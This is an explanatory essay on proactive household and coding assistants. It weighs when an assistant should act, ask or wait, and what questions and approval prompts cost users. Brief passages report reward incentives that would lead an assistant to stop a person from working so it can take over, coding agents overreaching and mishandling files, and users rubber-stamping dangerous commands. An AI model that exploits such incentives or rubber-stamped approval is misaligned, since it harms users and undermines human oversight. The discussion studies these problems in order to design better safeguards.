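On Friday Ruth comes down to the kitchen at ten past eight and says nothing. She eats cereal on most mornings, so the assistant could have her bowl on the table before she gets there. To decide whether to do that, it has to rely on the state of the kitchen and what it has seen on earlier mornings, because she hasn't yet said or done anything that shows what she wants.

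Patel and Chernova call anticipating unstated needs "unprompted assistance", the highest of their three levels. At each higher level, the robot lacks something it could use at the level below.

| Level | What the robot has to go on | Where this is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The goal, how the person will pursue it, the present state, the history | A factory with fixed steps |
| Collaborative | The goal, the present state, the history | Assembling a known product with a partner |
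| Unprompted | The present state and the history | A home |

The robot works towards one fixed goal at the lower two levels, but at the top level it may prepare for any goal the person will have later, including tomorrow's breakfast.

### A bowl in the right place and a bowl in the wrong one

In Patel and Chernova's model, people pursue goals because completing them has value. That value depends partly on things the robot can't see, such as hunger, tiredness and what other people are doing. The total value of a morning is

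V = Σ v(g, s, h),

summed over the goals g that the person completes, where s is the visible state of the home and h is the hidden state. Each of her actions also has a cost. The robot's contribution is again ΔV − ΔC, the change in value minus the change in cost.

Suppose breakfast is worth 20 units of effort to Ruth and takes eight moves of 1 unit each. She has to bring the bowl, spoon, cereal and milk to the table, then put all four away. The assistant might put the bowl on the table or in the study, where she ate on Wednesday. If the bowl is in the study, she spends 2 extra units of effort finding it.

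| What happens | Ruth's effort | Breakfast | ΔV − ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant does nothing | 8 | Eaten | 0 |
| Bowl on the table | 7 | Eaten | +1 |
| Bowl in the study, she finds it | 10 | Eaten | −2 |
| Bowl in the study, she gives up | 2 | Missed | −14 |

The last row shows why the measure needs both terms. The assistant made Ruth miss breakfast, and if the measure counted only effort, that would look like a saving of six units.

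If Ruth always finds the bowl in the end, a correct placement gains 1 and a wrong one loses 2, so the assistant has to be right more than two thirds of the time to be worth having. Even putting the bowl in the usual place is wrong on a morning when Ruth isn't hungry, because she has to put it back, and the assistant couldn't have known she wasn't hungry from anything in the kitchen.

### Two ways to predict what comes next

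Some methods infer a person's current goal from her actions and then plan towards it. When Ruth takes out the milk, cereal and coffee both become more likely, and once one of them is likely enough, the assistant fetches the other things she needs for it. CLIPS works in much the same way but also uses her words as evidence. According to Patel and Chernova, somebody has to supply these methods with a complete list of possible goals and labelled examples of past behaviour. The methods help only with a job that has already begun, and by the time the evidence makes clear which job it is, Ruth may have nearly finished. They also don't account for habits. A method that uses the same starting probabilities for everyone can't use the time of day to predict that Ruth will want coffee at eight, or predict that she takes it with cream and sugar.

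Other methods, such as SLaTe-PRO (2023) and STREAK (2025), predict routine actions directly. They learn which objects a person moves at which times, then make the predicted move for her, sometimes hours ahead. They can act without working out a goal, but they don't capture what the moves are for. If Ruth has porridge instead of cereal, such a method doesn't group both as breakfast. It also treats every move she makes as equally worth taking over, even if she likes making the coffee herself.

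### How GAP chooses an act

Patel and Chernova's system, GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning), combines the two approaches. Its only input is a log of object movements, with entries such as "08:10, bowl, cupboard to table".

At the end of each day, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) divides the log into episodes and names each one, so nobody has to list the goals in advance. It reuses names from earlier days where it can, but it can also change a name, merge two names for the same activity, or leave a stray move unlabelled. After a few days of oatmeal, for example, it might rename "cereal for breakfast" as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast".

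For each goal, GAP then builds a graph of how this person usually goes about it. Each point is a move, such as the milk going to the table, with its usual timing. The links record how often one move follows another.

During the day, GAP keeps 1,000 guesses about which activities are under way and how far along each one is. When Ruth moves something, GAP scores the move as the next step of an open activity, the start of a new one, or unexplained. Guesses that predicted the move well gain weight. If she reverses something the robot did, guesses that included that step as done lose weight.

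A separate network predicts which activity will come next and when it will start, in ten-minute steps. The planner now has two sources of suggestions, what Ruth is doing and what she will probably do next. It considers any placement with a confidence above 10 per cent, and then scores it on three further points:

- whether an earlier step with the same object is still to be done, since there is no point in putting a bowl in the sink before she has eaten from it;
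- whether it is too early;
- how often she has made use of this placement in the past instead of undoing it.

GAP starts by acting up to 30 minutes ahead and adjusts that time with experience. Each success lengthens the time for that particular move by about 1.7 minutes, and each reversal shortens it by about 3.3, so it settles when roughly one placement in three goes wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for bowls, but it would be unacceptable for clothes being sent to a charity shop.

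### Testing with a user who reacts

Researchers had usually tested such systems offline. They recorded a person's day, had the system choose an action at each point, and checked whether the person did it next. The recording stays the same whatever the robot does, so the test can't show whether a mistake, such as misplacing a bowl, would make the person late.

Patel and Chernova built a closed-loop test, in which the robot's actions change the home and the user responds to them. It runs in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with three households. Their routines cover several weeks and come from crowdsourced descriptions of daily life. The simulated user follows a script but skips any move the robot has already made. When the robot moves an object in a way that doesn't match her next planned move for it within two hours, GPT-4o-mini decides how she reacts. She can accept the change, undo it,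 or redirect the object to where she will need it. For example, if the robot leaves her cereal bowl on the counter instead of the table, she may eat at the counter.

A second version of the user follows the script without reacting. She picks up the bowl at the usual time, wherever the robot has left it.

The researchers reported two measures as percentages of the moves the user would have made alone. "Net saved" is the moves the robot spared her minus the extra moves she made to undo its mistakes. "Perturbed" is the moves she still made, but from an unexpected place. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 for a perfect assistant.

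Offline, SLaTe-PRO had an F1 of 0.634 and STREAK 0.677. With the reacting user, these fell to 0.216 and 0.002.

| Method | F1, reacting user | Net saved | Perturbed | Net saved, scripted user | Perturbed, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
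| GAP | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| Oracle | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

For every 100 moves the reacting user would have made alone, STREAK added about 160, even with a cap on how many acts it could take at once. The oracle knows every future move in the script and acts one time step ahead, but it still saves less than half of the work because it can't pre-empt several moves that fall within the same step. GAP therefore achieved about 40 per cent of the possible saving. Its results also varied little between households, whereas SLaTe-PRO's small average saving had a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

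GAP was less reliable when it acted further in advance. With the reacting user, about a quarter of its acts prepared for an activity she hadn't started. Of those, 53 per cent were right, compared with 62 per cent of the acts that supported a current activity.

The two main figures still have to be weighed against each other. If each perturbed move costs the user x extra moves' worth of effort, GAP's benefit is

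17.7 − 11.7x

per 100 moves, which is positive only while x is below about 1.5. Finding the bowl in the study cost Ruth 2. At that price GAP would leave the reacting user slightly worse off than no robot at all, although the scripted user would still gain. Patel and Chernova give every ordinary move the same cost and leave the extra cost of a perturbed one open, so their figures can't settle whether GAP is worth having.

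The language model did badly on its own even though GAP uses the same model to label activities, which suggests that GAP's structure accounts for most of the difference. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a current one might do much better alone. The simulated users are a bigger limitation, because they live alone, follow goals from a fixed data set, and try to save effort when deciding how to react. A real person might react differently, for example by tolerating a misplaced bowl for a week and then switching the robot off.

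### How acting changes the data

A prediction method learns from a home without a robot, but the robot changes the home as soon as it acts on the predictions. If it misplaces a bowl, the method then has to work from a kitchen arrangement it has never seen, which makes a second mistake more likely.

Patel and Chernova use a simple model to describe how a robot's errors compound. The robot starts with a probability ε of erring at each step, and each error raises that probability by k. After (1 − ε)/k errors, it is wrong every time. If it starts at 10 per cent and each error adds one percentage point, that takes 90 errors, or about 235 steps on average, because the errors come faster and faster. In an offline test, the same robot would keep erring 10 per cent of the time, because the recording puts the bowl back after every mistake.

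The model is too pessimistic about an ordinary home, where Ruth also puts the bowl back. But she doesn't correct every mistake, and the ones she leaves can get into the training data. Suppose the assistant puts a mug on her desk by mistake and she doesn't bother to move it. The log now shows that the mug went to the desk, and when the assistant next retrains, it may treat its own mistake as part of the household routine.

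One experiment separated the two problems. The robot only watched for most of the period and began to act in the last five days, so its training data contained none of its own acts. GAP then saved 36.1 per cent of the scripted user's moves, compared with 30.8 per cent when it acted and retrained throughout. SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2 per cent instead of 16.6 per cent. In another test with the scripted user, leaving rejected acts out of the training data lowered the net saving by 14.3 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the filtered data no longer resembled the home where the robot had to work.

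GAP does better partly because it tracks goals as well as moves. If Ruth eats at the counter because the bowl is there, GAP can still recognise breakfast and get the milk. It also avoids repeating a placement she has just rejected.

A good assistant also changes the routines it learns from. In Patel and Chernova's example, a busy person always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once the robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she has time to make a vegetable omelette. A robot that learned only from her earlier breakfasts would not predict that she needs vegetables chopped. The simulation leaves this out because its users can start a planned activity earlier but can't take up a new one.

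### What happened with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant in Minecraft with people who could react to it. The assistant, AssistanceZero, plays an assistance game, in which it shares the player's reward but isn't given the plan of the house. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the player will do next. The assistant then uses both predictions to search for a sequence of actions that should help.

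A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks made it a little more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. The assistant can then gain by stopping the player from building and doing the work itself, an incentive that the shared reward removes. Similarly, a kitchen robot that earned a point for every bowl it fetched would benefit if Ruth couldn't reach the bowls.

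The assistant also needed a realistic simulated player to practise with. The best simulated players combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions. Assistants that practised with players trained only to build efficiently did worst, because real people build more slowly and less directly.

Sixteen participants then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They weren't told which helper was which. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

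The AssistanceZero result is the best evidence here that a system can help real people without being told their goal. It applies to the first few minutes of a job, when the assistant can watch somebody start. It is little evidence about Friday's bowl, because AssistanceZero didn't have to decide whether anyone wanted a house. The players also knew exactly what they wanted, because they could see the finished house as a transparent outline on the screen, whereas Ruth often doesn't know exactly what she wants.

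### Learning a routine in a few days

The system in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* stores a person's routine as a page of text that a model can read and revise. The text divides an activity into phases, such as preparing a meal, eating and working. For each phase, it lists how the robot should respond to particular cues and which events lead to the next phase. When the robot sees an empty bowl, for example, it should bring cereal if the user has just sat down, but clear up if she has finished eating.

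Once a second, a vision-language model (Qwen 3.5) reads the memory, looks at recent camera images, and either picks a task or does nothing. At the end of the day, it reviews the recording for jobs the user had to do herself and rewrites the memory.

The researchers filmed one person's breakfast at a desk on five days. On the first day, the system never correctly predicted that it should bring the milk. After one nightly revision of its memory, its F1 for that task was 0.84, while the same model without a memory stayed close to zero all week. The average delay before the system suggested the right help fell from about five seconds to one. When the user switched to a routine with vitamins instead of cereal, the old memory at first made the system perform worse than it would have with no memory, but one nightly revision largely fixed that.

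It also made more unneeded suggestions over time. When the right choice was to do nothing, it suggested a task 10 per cent of the time on the first day and 26 per cent on the fifth. Some of these false alarms came when the user briefly picked something up without meaning to start the next step. The researchers think the robot should often ask the user in such cases, but their system has no way to do so. They also scored the predictions on recorded videos that they had labelled themselves, so the test could not capture how a mistake, such as taking the milk away while the user was pouring it, would change what the user did next.

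*Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub, 2026) describes GLOBE, a system that needs less computation. GLOBE counts how often each activity has followed each sequence of earlier activities, and does the same for objects. If it hasn't seen the whole sequence before, it tries a shorter one. When its best prediction for an object has a probability below 0.5, it gives a language model (GPT-4.1) a short list of candidates to choose from.

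GLOBE averaged an F1 of 0.73 on the same kind of household data that Patel and Chernova used, against 0.74 for SLaTe-PRO, and it trained in 8 seconds, while SLaTe-PRO took more than three hours. Counting alone gave 0.72, so the language model added very little on clean data. Gonzalez and colleagues then had a language model invent disturbances, such as a dog pushing a cup or a toddler dropping a spoon. GLOBE beat SLaTe-PRO by 0.2 with a simulated pet, by 0.09 with a person who tidied up or moved things for convenience, and by 0.05 with a toddler, although it was worse at predicting objects with the toddler.

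A home with Ben in it needs that kind of robustness. But this was also an offline test, and SLaTe-PRO showed that a system with a good offline score can still go badly wrong when users react to it. Gonzalez and colleagues have demonstrated the system on a real robot but haven't yet run a study with users. GLOBE also responds to uncertainty by making a better-informed guess, without checking whether it would be better to leave the coffee where it is.

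### Habit is not desire

All these household systems learn what people usually do, which may not be what they want, as with Daniel's cake. Ruth may make Ben's packed lunch because she enjoys it or because nobody else will, and the log of object movements would be the same either way.

For many chores, the difference doesn't matter. If Ruth is going to fetch a bowl anyway, putting it on the table saves her the trouble, whatever she thinks about cereal. The assistant leaves the choice of breakfast to her, and if she wants something else, she only has to put the bowl back. A questionnaire wouldn't necessarily do better. Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, points out that what people say they would prefer in an imagined situation may not match what they prefer while doing the task. He argues that robots can learn more from how people naturally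 behave during the task, including how they correct the robot.

This works for setting out a bowl but less well for taking over the whole activity. Patel and Chernova's theory can account for the packed lunch, because the cost it assigns to a task can reflect how much someone enjoys doing it. But in their experiment every move has the same cost, so a robot that made Ben's lunch would get full credit for taking away something Ruth likes doing.

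Knowing people's habits also doesn't help with the jobs they forget, such as Ruth's washing. In the closed-loop experiment, nearly all the benefit came from doing things the user would have done anyway, and ΔV was about zero by design. When Ruth asked the assistant to keep an eye on what the family needs, she was probably also hoping for some help with jobs they would otherwise forget. To give that help, the assistant needs general knowledge as well as knowledge of her habits. For example, it needs to know what happens to wet clothes overnight.

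### Watching the home

An assistant can only learn a routine by observing it. The desk robot recorded its user with two fixed cameras and went through the day's video in its nightly revision. To know that Daniel's letter has been lying unopened for four days, the household assistant must have been watching the hall all that time. It will also have seen Ben and the guest there, who never asked for an assistant.

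GAP shows that a system can work with much less data, since it uses no images or sound, but its log is still revealing. On one simulated sample day, the resident puts the toothpaste away at 06:20, cooks chicken and pasta for one, gets out a single wine glass at 19:30 and fetches a guitar at 20:40. Anyone who read a month of these logs would know when she gets up, how often she drinks and whether she has company.

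A household assistant should limit what it observes and keeps. Families may accept that a live-in housekeeper knows just as much about them in return for her help, but she doesn't log the time of every glass of wine, and nobody can copy what she remembers. To set out breakfast, the assistant needs to observe only the kitchen between seven and nine. Once it has a page of rules about someone's breakfast, it may no longer need the video they came from. Where the processing happens also matters. GLOBE sends recent activities and objects to an outside language model when it is unsure, and Gonzalez and colleagues plan to move to smaller models that run on the robot, mainly to make the system faster.

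These limits make the assistant less useful, since one that doesn't watch the hall won't notice the letter. The family may well prefer the limits, but they can only make that choice if somebody tells them what the assistant has to see to give each kind of help.

### Help that changes what people want

If cereal is on the table every morning, Ruth will probably eat more cereal. The log will then show that she eats it nearly every day, and the assistant will be more confident about putting it out. GAP counts a placement as successful when the user builds on it, so it can't distinguish a breakfast she wanted from one she ate because it was there. Newman also notes that people's preferences may change while working with a robot.

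The difficulty goes deeper than a bad measurement. Write H(π) for the goals people form in response to the assistant's way of behaving, π. According to Patel and Chernova, the best assistant is the one that makes

V(π, H(π))

as large as possible, where V is the value to the user after subtracting her own effort. The assistant's behaviour appears twice, because it serves her goals and also affects which goals she has. Suppose porridge used to be worth 5 to Ruth and cereal 4, and porridge is harder for the robot to make. After a few months of cereal, the values may have swapped. By her new standards the assistant is doing very well, and nothing in the formula objects to how she came by them.

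The best reply is that all help affects what people want, often for the better. The person with time for an omelette also changed her breakfast because of a robot. Patel and Chernova consider such changes valuable because she moves on to something she finds more worthwhile. An assistant that refused to influence anyone could do almost nothing. The important question seems to be whether she still has a real choice. Having more time gave her the option of making an omelette, whereas the cereal replaced the porridge because it was there first.

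That distinction is easier to draw in the simulation than in a real household's log, because the researchers know from the script what the user would have done alone. After six months with an assistant, nobody knows what Ruth would do without one. The family could learn something by occasionally having the assistant leave breakfast alone for a week. If Ruth goes back to porridge, she was eating cereal because it was on the table. If she keeps eating cereal, she may always have liked it or may have got used to it, and a week is too short to tell which.

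## Choosing between acting, asking and waiting

The systems that set out breakfast could move the bowl or leave it, but could not ask Ruth where she wanted it. Being unable to ask hardly matters for a bowl, but it does matter for the bag of clothes, which is still by the front door on Friday. The assistant can take the bag to the charity shop, ask what it is for, or leave it alone.

### Two thresholds

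LookOut, an experimental Microsoft program of the late 1990s, had the same three options when a user opened an e-mail. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how it used the message's wording to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing, whichever had the highest expected value.

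For the bag, let p be the probability that the family means it for charity. Taking it there is worth 10 if they do and −20 if they don't. (The loss was 100 when the clothes were gone for good, but suppose now that the shop would sell them back.) Asking costs 2 because it interrupts Ruth, and waiting is worth 0. If Ruth always answers correctly and the assistant does what she says, the expected values are

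take: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

ask: 10p − 2

wait: 0.

| Probability of charity | Take | Ask | Wait | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −1 | 0 | Wait |
| 27% | −11.9 | 0.7 | 0 | Ask |
| 60% | −2 | 4 | 0 | Ask |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Take |

The assistant should wait if the probability that the bag is meant for charity is below 20 per cent, ask if it is between 20 and 90 per cent, and take the bag if it is above 90 per cent. It estimated this probability at 60 per cent before it looked inside the bag and at 27 per cent after it saw the jacket with the missing button, so it should ask in both cases.

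More generally, if a correct act gains B, a wrong one loses L and asking loses c, the assistant should ask when the probability that the act is correct exceeds c/B, and act without asking when it exceeds 1 − c/L. The second threshold depends only on how bad a mistake is compared with a question. Ruth probably can't say whether she wants a threshold of 0.9, but she may know that one wrong trip to the charity shop would annoy her as much as ten questions, which gives the same threshold.

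If the shop were next door and the penalty for a mistake were only 1, taking the bag would be better than asking, whatever the probability, and better than waiting if the probability were above about 0.09. If the bag held her grandmother's wedding dress and the penalty were 200, the assistant should take it without asking only if the probability were above 0.99.

Waiting isn't always worth 0, either, because the wet washing will smell by morning. If waiting is worth -10 when Ruth wants the job done, and the other values stay the same, asking is better than waiting once the probability that she wants it is above 0.1, instead of 0.2. Horvitz notes that the values also depend on what the user is doing. An unwanted action is worse when the user is deep in other work, and failing to take a wanted one is worse when the user is in a hurry. LookOut had default values, but users could enter their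 own or set the two thresholds directly.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information of a question is the expected improvement in the outcome from hearing the answer before deciding:

VoI = E[ max EV(a | answer) ] − max EV(a).

Each maximum runs over the acts a that the assistant could take, and the expectation runs over the answers the user might give. At 60 per cent, the best the assistant can do without asking is leave the bag, for a value of 0. If it hears the truth first, it takes the bag 60 per cent of the time and gains 10, an average of 6. The question is therefore worth 6 and costs 2. At 95 per cent, taking the bag unasked is already worth 8.5 and the truth would raise that only to 9.5, so a question that costs 2 isn't worth asking. (This is the same calculation as for Daniel's veto over the bakery order, except that consulting him was free.)

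Like the gain from the veto, the value of information is never negative for an assistant that reasons well. It is positive only if the answer could change what the assistant does.

The value of information is therefore different from the reduction in uncertainty, which many systems use to choose their questions. Suppose Ruth has said that the bag isn't for charity, and the assistant, which hasn't looked inside, thinks it is three times as likely to be for the tailor as for the cousin. Asking which of them it is for would remove all the remaining uncertainty (0.56 nats). But if the family always makes the trips to the tailor and the cousin itself, the assistant will leave the bag where it is whatever the answer, so the question has no value.

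The two measures can also rank questions differently. After looking at the jacket, the assistant thinks there is a 68 per cent chance that the bag is for the tailor, a 27 per cent chance that it is for charity and a 5 per cent chance that it is for the cousin. It can ask one yes-or-no question.

| Question | Uncertainty removed | Value of information | Value after a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it for the tailor?" | 0.63 nats | 1.8 | −0.2 |
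| "Is it for charity?" | 0.59 nats | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Asking about the tailor removes more uncertainty, but a "no" still leaves a 14 per cent chance that the clothes are for the cousin. Asking about charity settles the assistant's only decision.

### How REVOIR decides

The calculation for the bag is easy because there are only three possible intents and their values are given. REVOIR, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to supply this information when it is missing. It treats the conversation as an assistance game in which questions and answers carry penalties.

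Suppose Daniel asks for an omelette. REVOIR first has the model list several omelettes he might want, such as one fried in butter, one without dairy, or one with herbs. The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits everything he has said so far, and the scores become weights that add up to one. After each reply, REVOIR revises the list and the weights.

REVOIR then calculates the value of acting now. The model proposes an omelette and scores it against each possible intent, and REVOIR takes the weighted average. A butter omelette might average 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it would be useless if Daniel avoids dairy.

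To estimate the value of asking, the model drafts a few questions. For each question and each intent on the list, it simulates the answer Daniel would give if he had that intent. REVOIR updates the weights after each simulated answer, calculates what the omelette would then be worth, and averages the results. If "What do you usually have in your omelette?" leads to an average of 0.95 and the penalty for asking is 0.05, asking is worth 0.90. REVOIR asks the best question if doing so is worth more than acting, and otherwise starts cooking.

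Daniel might also correct the assistant afterwards, and earlier work on clarifying questions mostly ignored this by ending the conversation as soon as the assistant acted. Suppose the assistant is 60 per cent sure which mug he wants, the right mug is worth 10, and both a question and a correction cost him 1. If it asks first, he gets the right mug for a total of 9. If it brings its best guess and he sends it back when it is wrong, the total is

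0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 1) = 9.6.

When the assistant acts without asking, the user has to correct only its mistakes instead of answering a question every time. This works for mugs because a wrong mug does no harm before he corrects it. It doesn't work for the bag of clothes if he finds out about the mistake only after the shop has sold them.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. With a small Llama model and the most generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when its first answer was final. When a simulated user could correct its answers, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions, received 1.3 corrections and gave answers that were about as good. With corrections allowed, a competing method that kept asking until its confidence was high enough needed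 about 10 questions and 2 corrections, and gave worse answers than REVOIR. Choosing questions by how much uncertainty they removed worked nearly as well as REVOIR in some tests but needed more questions.

Real users may not correct mistakes as reliably as the simulated user did. Nine people judged some of the logged conversations as if they were the user and accepted 10 of the 18 answers the simulated user had rejected. Some of those answers conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. An assistant that skips a question because it expects a correction could therefore make a mistake that nobody points out.

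### Breakfast for sixteen people

Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) built the household test *ADAPT* because language models tend to assume preferences instead of asking about them. It has 8 breakfast tasks, such as "Prepare omelet for breakfast", and 16 invented people with about 14 preferences each, such as wanting non-dairy milk or having drinks served before food. On average, between five and six preferences apply to a task. The assistant works in a kitchen described in text and can ask open-ended questions of a language model playing the person. Short programs then check which of the person's preferences the breakfast satisfied.

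Patel and colleagues also trained a model to ask questions. Their method, Reflection-DPO, uses a "teacher" model that is given the person's preferences and a "student" model that isn't. Whenever the two would act differently, for example because the teacher would add almonds to the cereal, the student generates a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. If the question makes the student sufficiently more likely to choose the almonds, it becomes a training example. Otherwise the teacher's action becomes the example, unless the student would have assigned it too low a probability.

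| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained model, free to ask | 34.7% | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Teacher, knows every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

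REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences when it had examples, compared with about 44 per cent for the trained model, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat the model that always asked.

That last result is due to the examples, which are the full preference lists of the people in the familiar group. They indicate what sort of thing people care about at breakfast. Without them, REVOIR only matched the model that always asked, though it asked 2 questions instead of 22. For familiar people, the examples included the list of the person it was serving, so 56 per cent is the fairer figure. A new household has no such lists, although a manufacturer could supply some from other homes.

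The untrained model asked slightly more questions than REVOIR but satisfied far fewer preferences, so the number of questions explains little of the difference. Treating each preference separately seems to have helped most, because REVOIR could assign 72 per cent confidence to one ingredient and 31 per cent to another. A version that weighed complete preference lists did no better than ordinary prompting unless it had examples.

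The comparison has other weaknesses. REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, while the rival figures come from Patel and colleagues' original runs, in which the models could ask at any point. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think this put REVOIR at a disadvantage. But REVOIR also had an advantage, because the same 2024 Llama model ran it and simulated the user. The model was therefore predicting the answers of a copy of itself, which would be easier to predict than Ruth's.

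REVOIR may also stop asking too early. It stopped after two questions in this test, where asking carried almost no penalty, because it expected no further benefit. The teacher's score suggests that there was more to learn. One reason could be that REVOIR looks only one question ahead. "Is anyone coming to dinner?" may seem useless if the assistant would cook the same meal either way, but a "yes" makes it worth asking whether the guest eats meat. Asking more would not solve everything, since even the teacher, which knew every preference, failed to satisfy a third of them.

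### More reasoning, fewer questions

In the test with factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models asked fewer clarifying questions when they reasoned for longer. With ordinary prompting, they ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked very few questions above the low setting. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. Better answers didn't consistently make up for the missing questions. The researchers suggest that the models spend the extra effort on composing an answer and little of it on checking whether they have understood the request.

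If that carries over to a home, an assistant on its highest setting would plan the trip well but take the clothes to the wrong place. But these were small models answering factual questions, where a wrong answer does little harm. Larger models may behave differently when an act can't be undone.

Not asking was sometimes the better strategy. Given time to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the Santa from each version of the film, and these long answers scored higher than any of the results from asking, though the scoring didn't penalise length. At breakfast the assistant can similarly put both the oat milk and the cow's milk on the table, which is less trouble for Ruth than answering a question. It can't cover both options when the choice is between taking the bag to the tailor and taking it to the charity shop.

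### What questions cost

So far, each question has carried a fixed penalty of 2 points. In practice, the penalty depends on when the assistant asks and how often it has asked before, and answers can become less reliable.

Interruptions bother people even when they do no measurable harm. Mirsky's *Bad AI, Good AI* describes an experiment in which a robot interrupted its human teammate to find out about her task, and the interruptions varied in timing, content and distance. People found the interrupting robot significantly less helpful even when the team's performance didn't fall. A designer who counts only lost minutes will therefore underestimate how much questions bother people.

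A well-timed question is less disruptive. Horvitz found that people looked at longer e-mails for longer before opening the calendar, up to a limit, so LookOut timed its offers of help to match. With the figures for the bag, asking is never the best option once the penalty for a question exceeds about 6.7. If Ruth is in a meeting and the penalty would be 7, the assistant shouldn't ask, whatever the probability. It also has no reason to guess, because the bag can stay where it is until she gets home and the penalty is 2 again.

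Frequent questions cause a different problem, because people stop reading them. The best evidence comes from coding agents, many of which ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, because most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands. But in a test with dangerous commands, people caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent, according to the software vendor Hyrax, which was relaying Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Independent figures would be useful, because Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

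Suppose Ruth became as inattentive about the bag as those people were late in a session. She approves every correct trip and also 95 per cent of the wrong ones. At 60 per cent, an assistant that asks and takes her "yes" at face value can expect

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.95 × 20 − 2 = −3.6,

which is worse than leaving the bag alone. She would have to catch at least half of the mistakes for the question to be worth asking. The assistant would also have somebody's approval for its mistake, which may make the household think its safeguards are working.

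Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving a short command to run a set-up script authorises whatever the script contains. Similarly, a user who said yes to "Shall I do the evening routine?" would be approving every step in the routine without seeing what the steps were.

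The simplest remedy is a button that always allows an action once clicked. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this the most common approach in products and the worst for long-term security, because every click permanently extends what the agent may do unasked. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a simulated day of agent actions to compare rules that users write in advance with approval of each action and with automated review. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

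Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about their own decisions. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since the user may just be tired of being asked. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. If Ruth says no to the charity shop on Friday, an assistant that learns from her answers needs to know whether she means that this bag isn't for charity, that Friday is a bad day, or that the assistant should never give clothes away.

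### Questions that suggest their answer

"Shall I take this bag to the charity shop?" is quick to answer, but it suggests one interpretation to someone who may be only half listening. Asking "What is this bag for?" avoids that and allows an answer that isn't on the assistant's list, such as that the clothes belong to the guest. In the ADAPT test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instructed REVOIR to avoid yes-or-no questions and prefer open ones, though they didn't measure the effect. Open questions take more effort to answer, so a narrow one may still be better when the assistant has only one decision to make and Ruth is paying attention.

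Ruth may also have no preference and make up an answer on the spot, as with the carton one-third full of milk, and the assistant may then follow that answer for years. ADAPT avoids this by telling its simulated people to say when they are flexible, but real people often just answer. An assistant could reduce the problem by asking whether something matters to her before asking how she wants it.

### When nobody answers

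LookOut asked its question, waited, and then apologised and disappeared if the user didn't respond. It waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help. Horvitz compares this to a courteous butler who notices that his employer is too busy to reply.

If Ruth doesn't answer a question about the bag, the assistant can safely treat that as a no. With a 60 per cent probability of charity and a 50 per cent chance that she answers her phone, asking is worth 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 1, so the assistant should still ask. If the chance of an answer is below one in three, it shouldn't bother her. The washing can't wait, so the assistant has to decide in advance what it will do without an answer. It should preferably choose something acceptable under every reading, such as hanging everything on the rack, where the jumper can't shrink.

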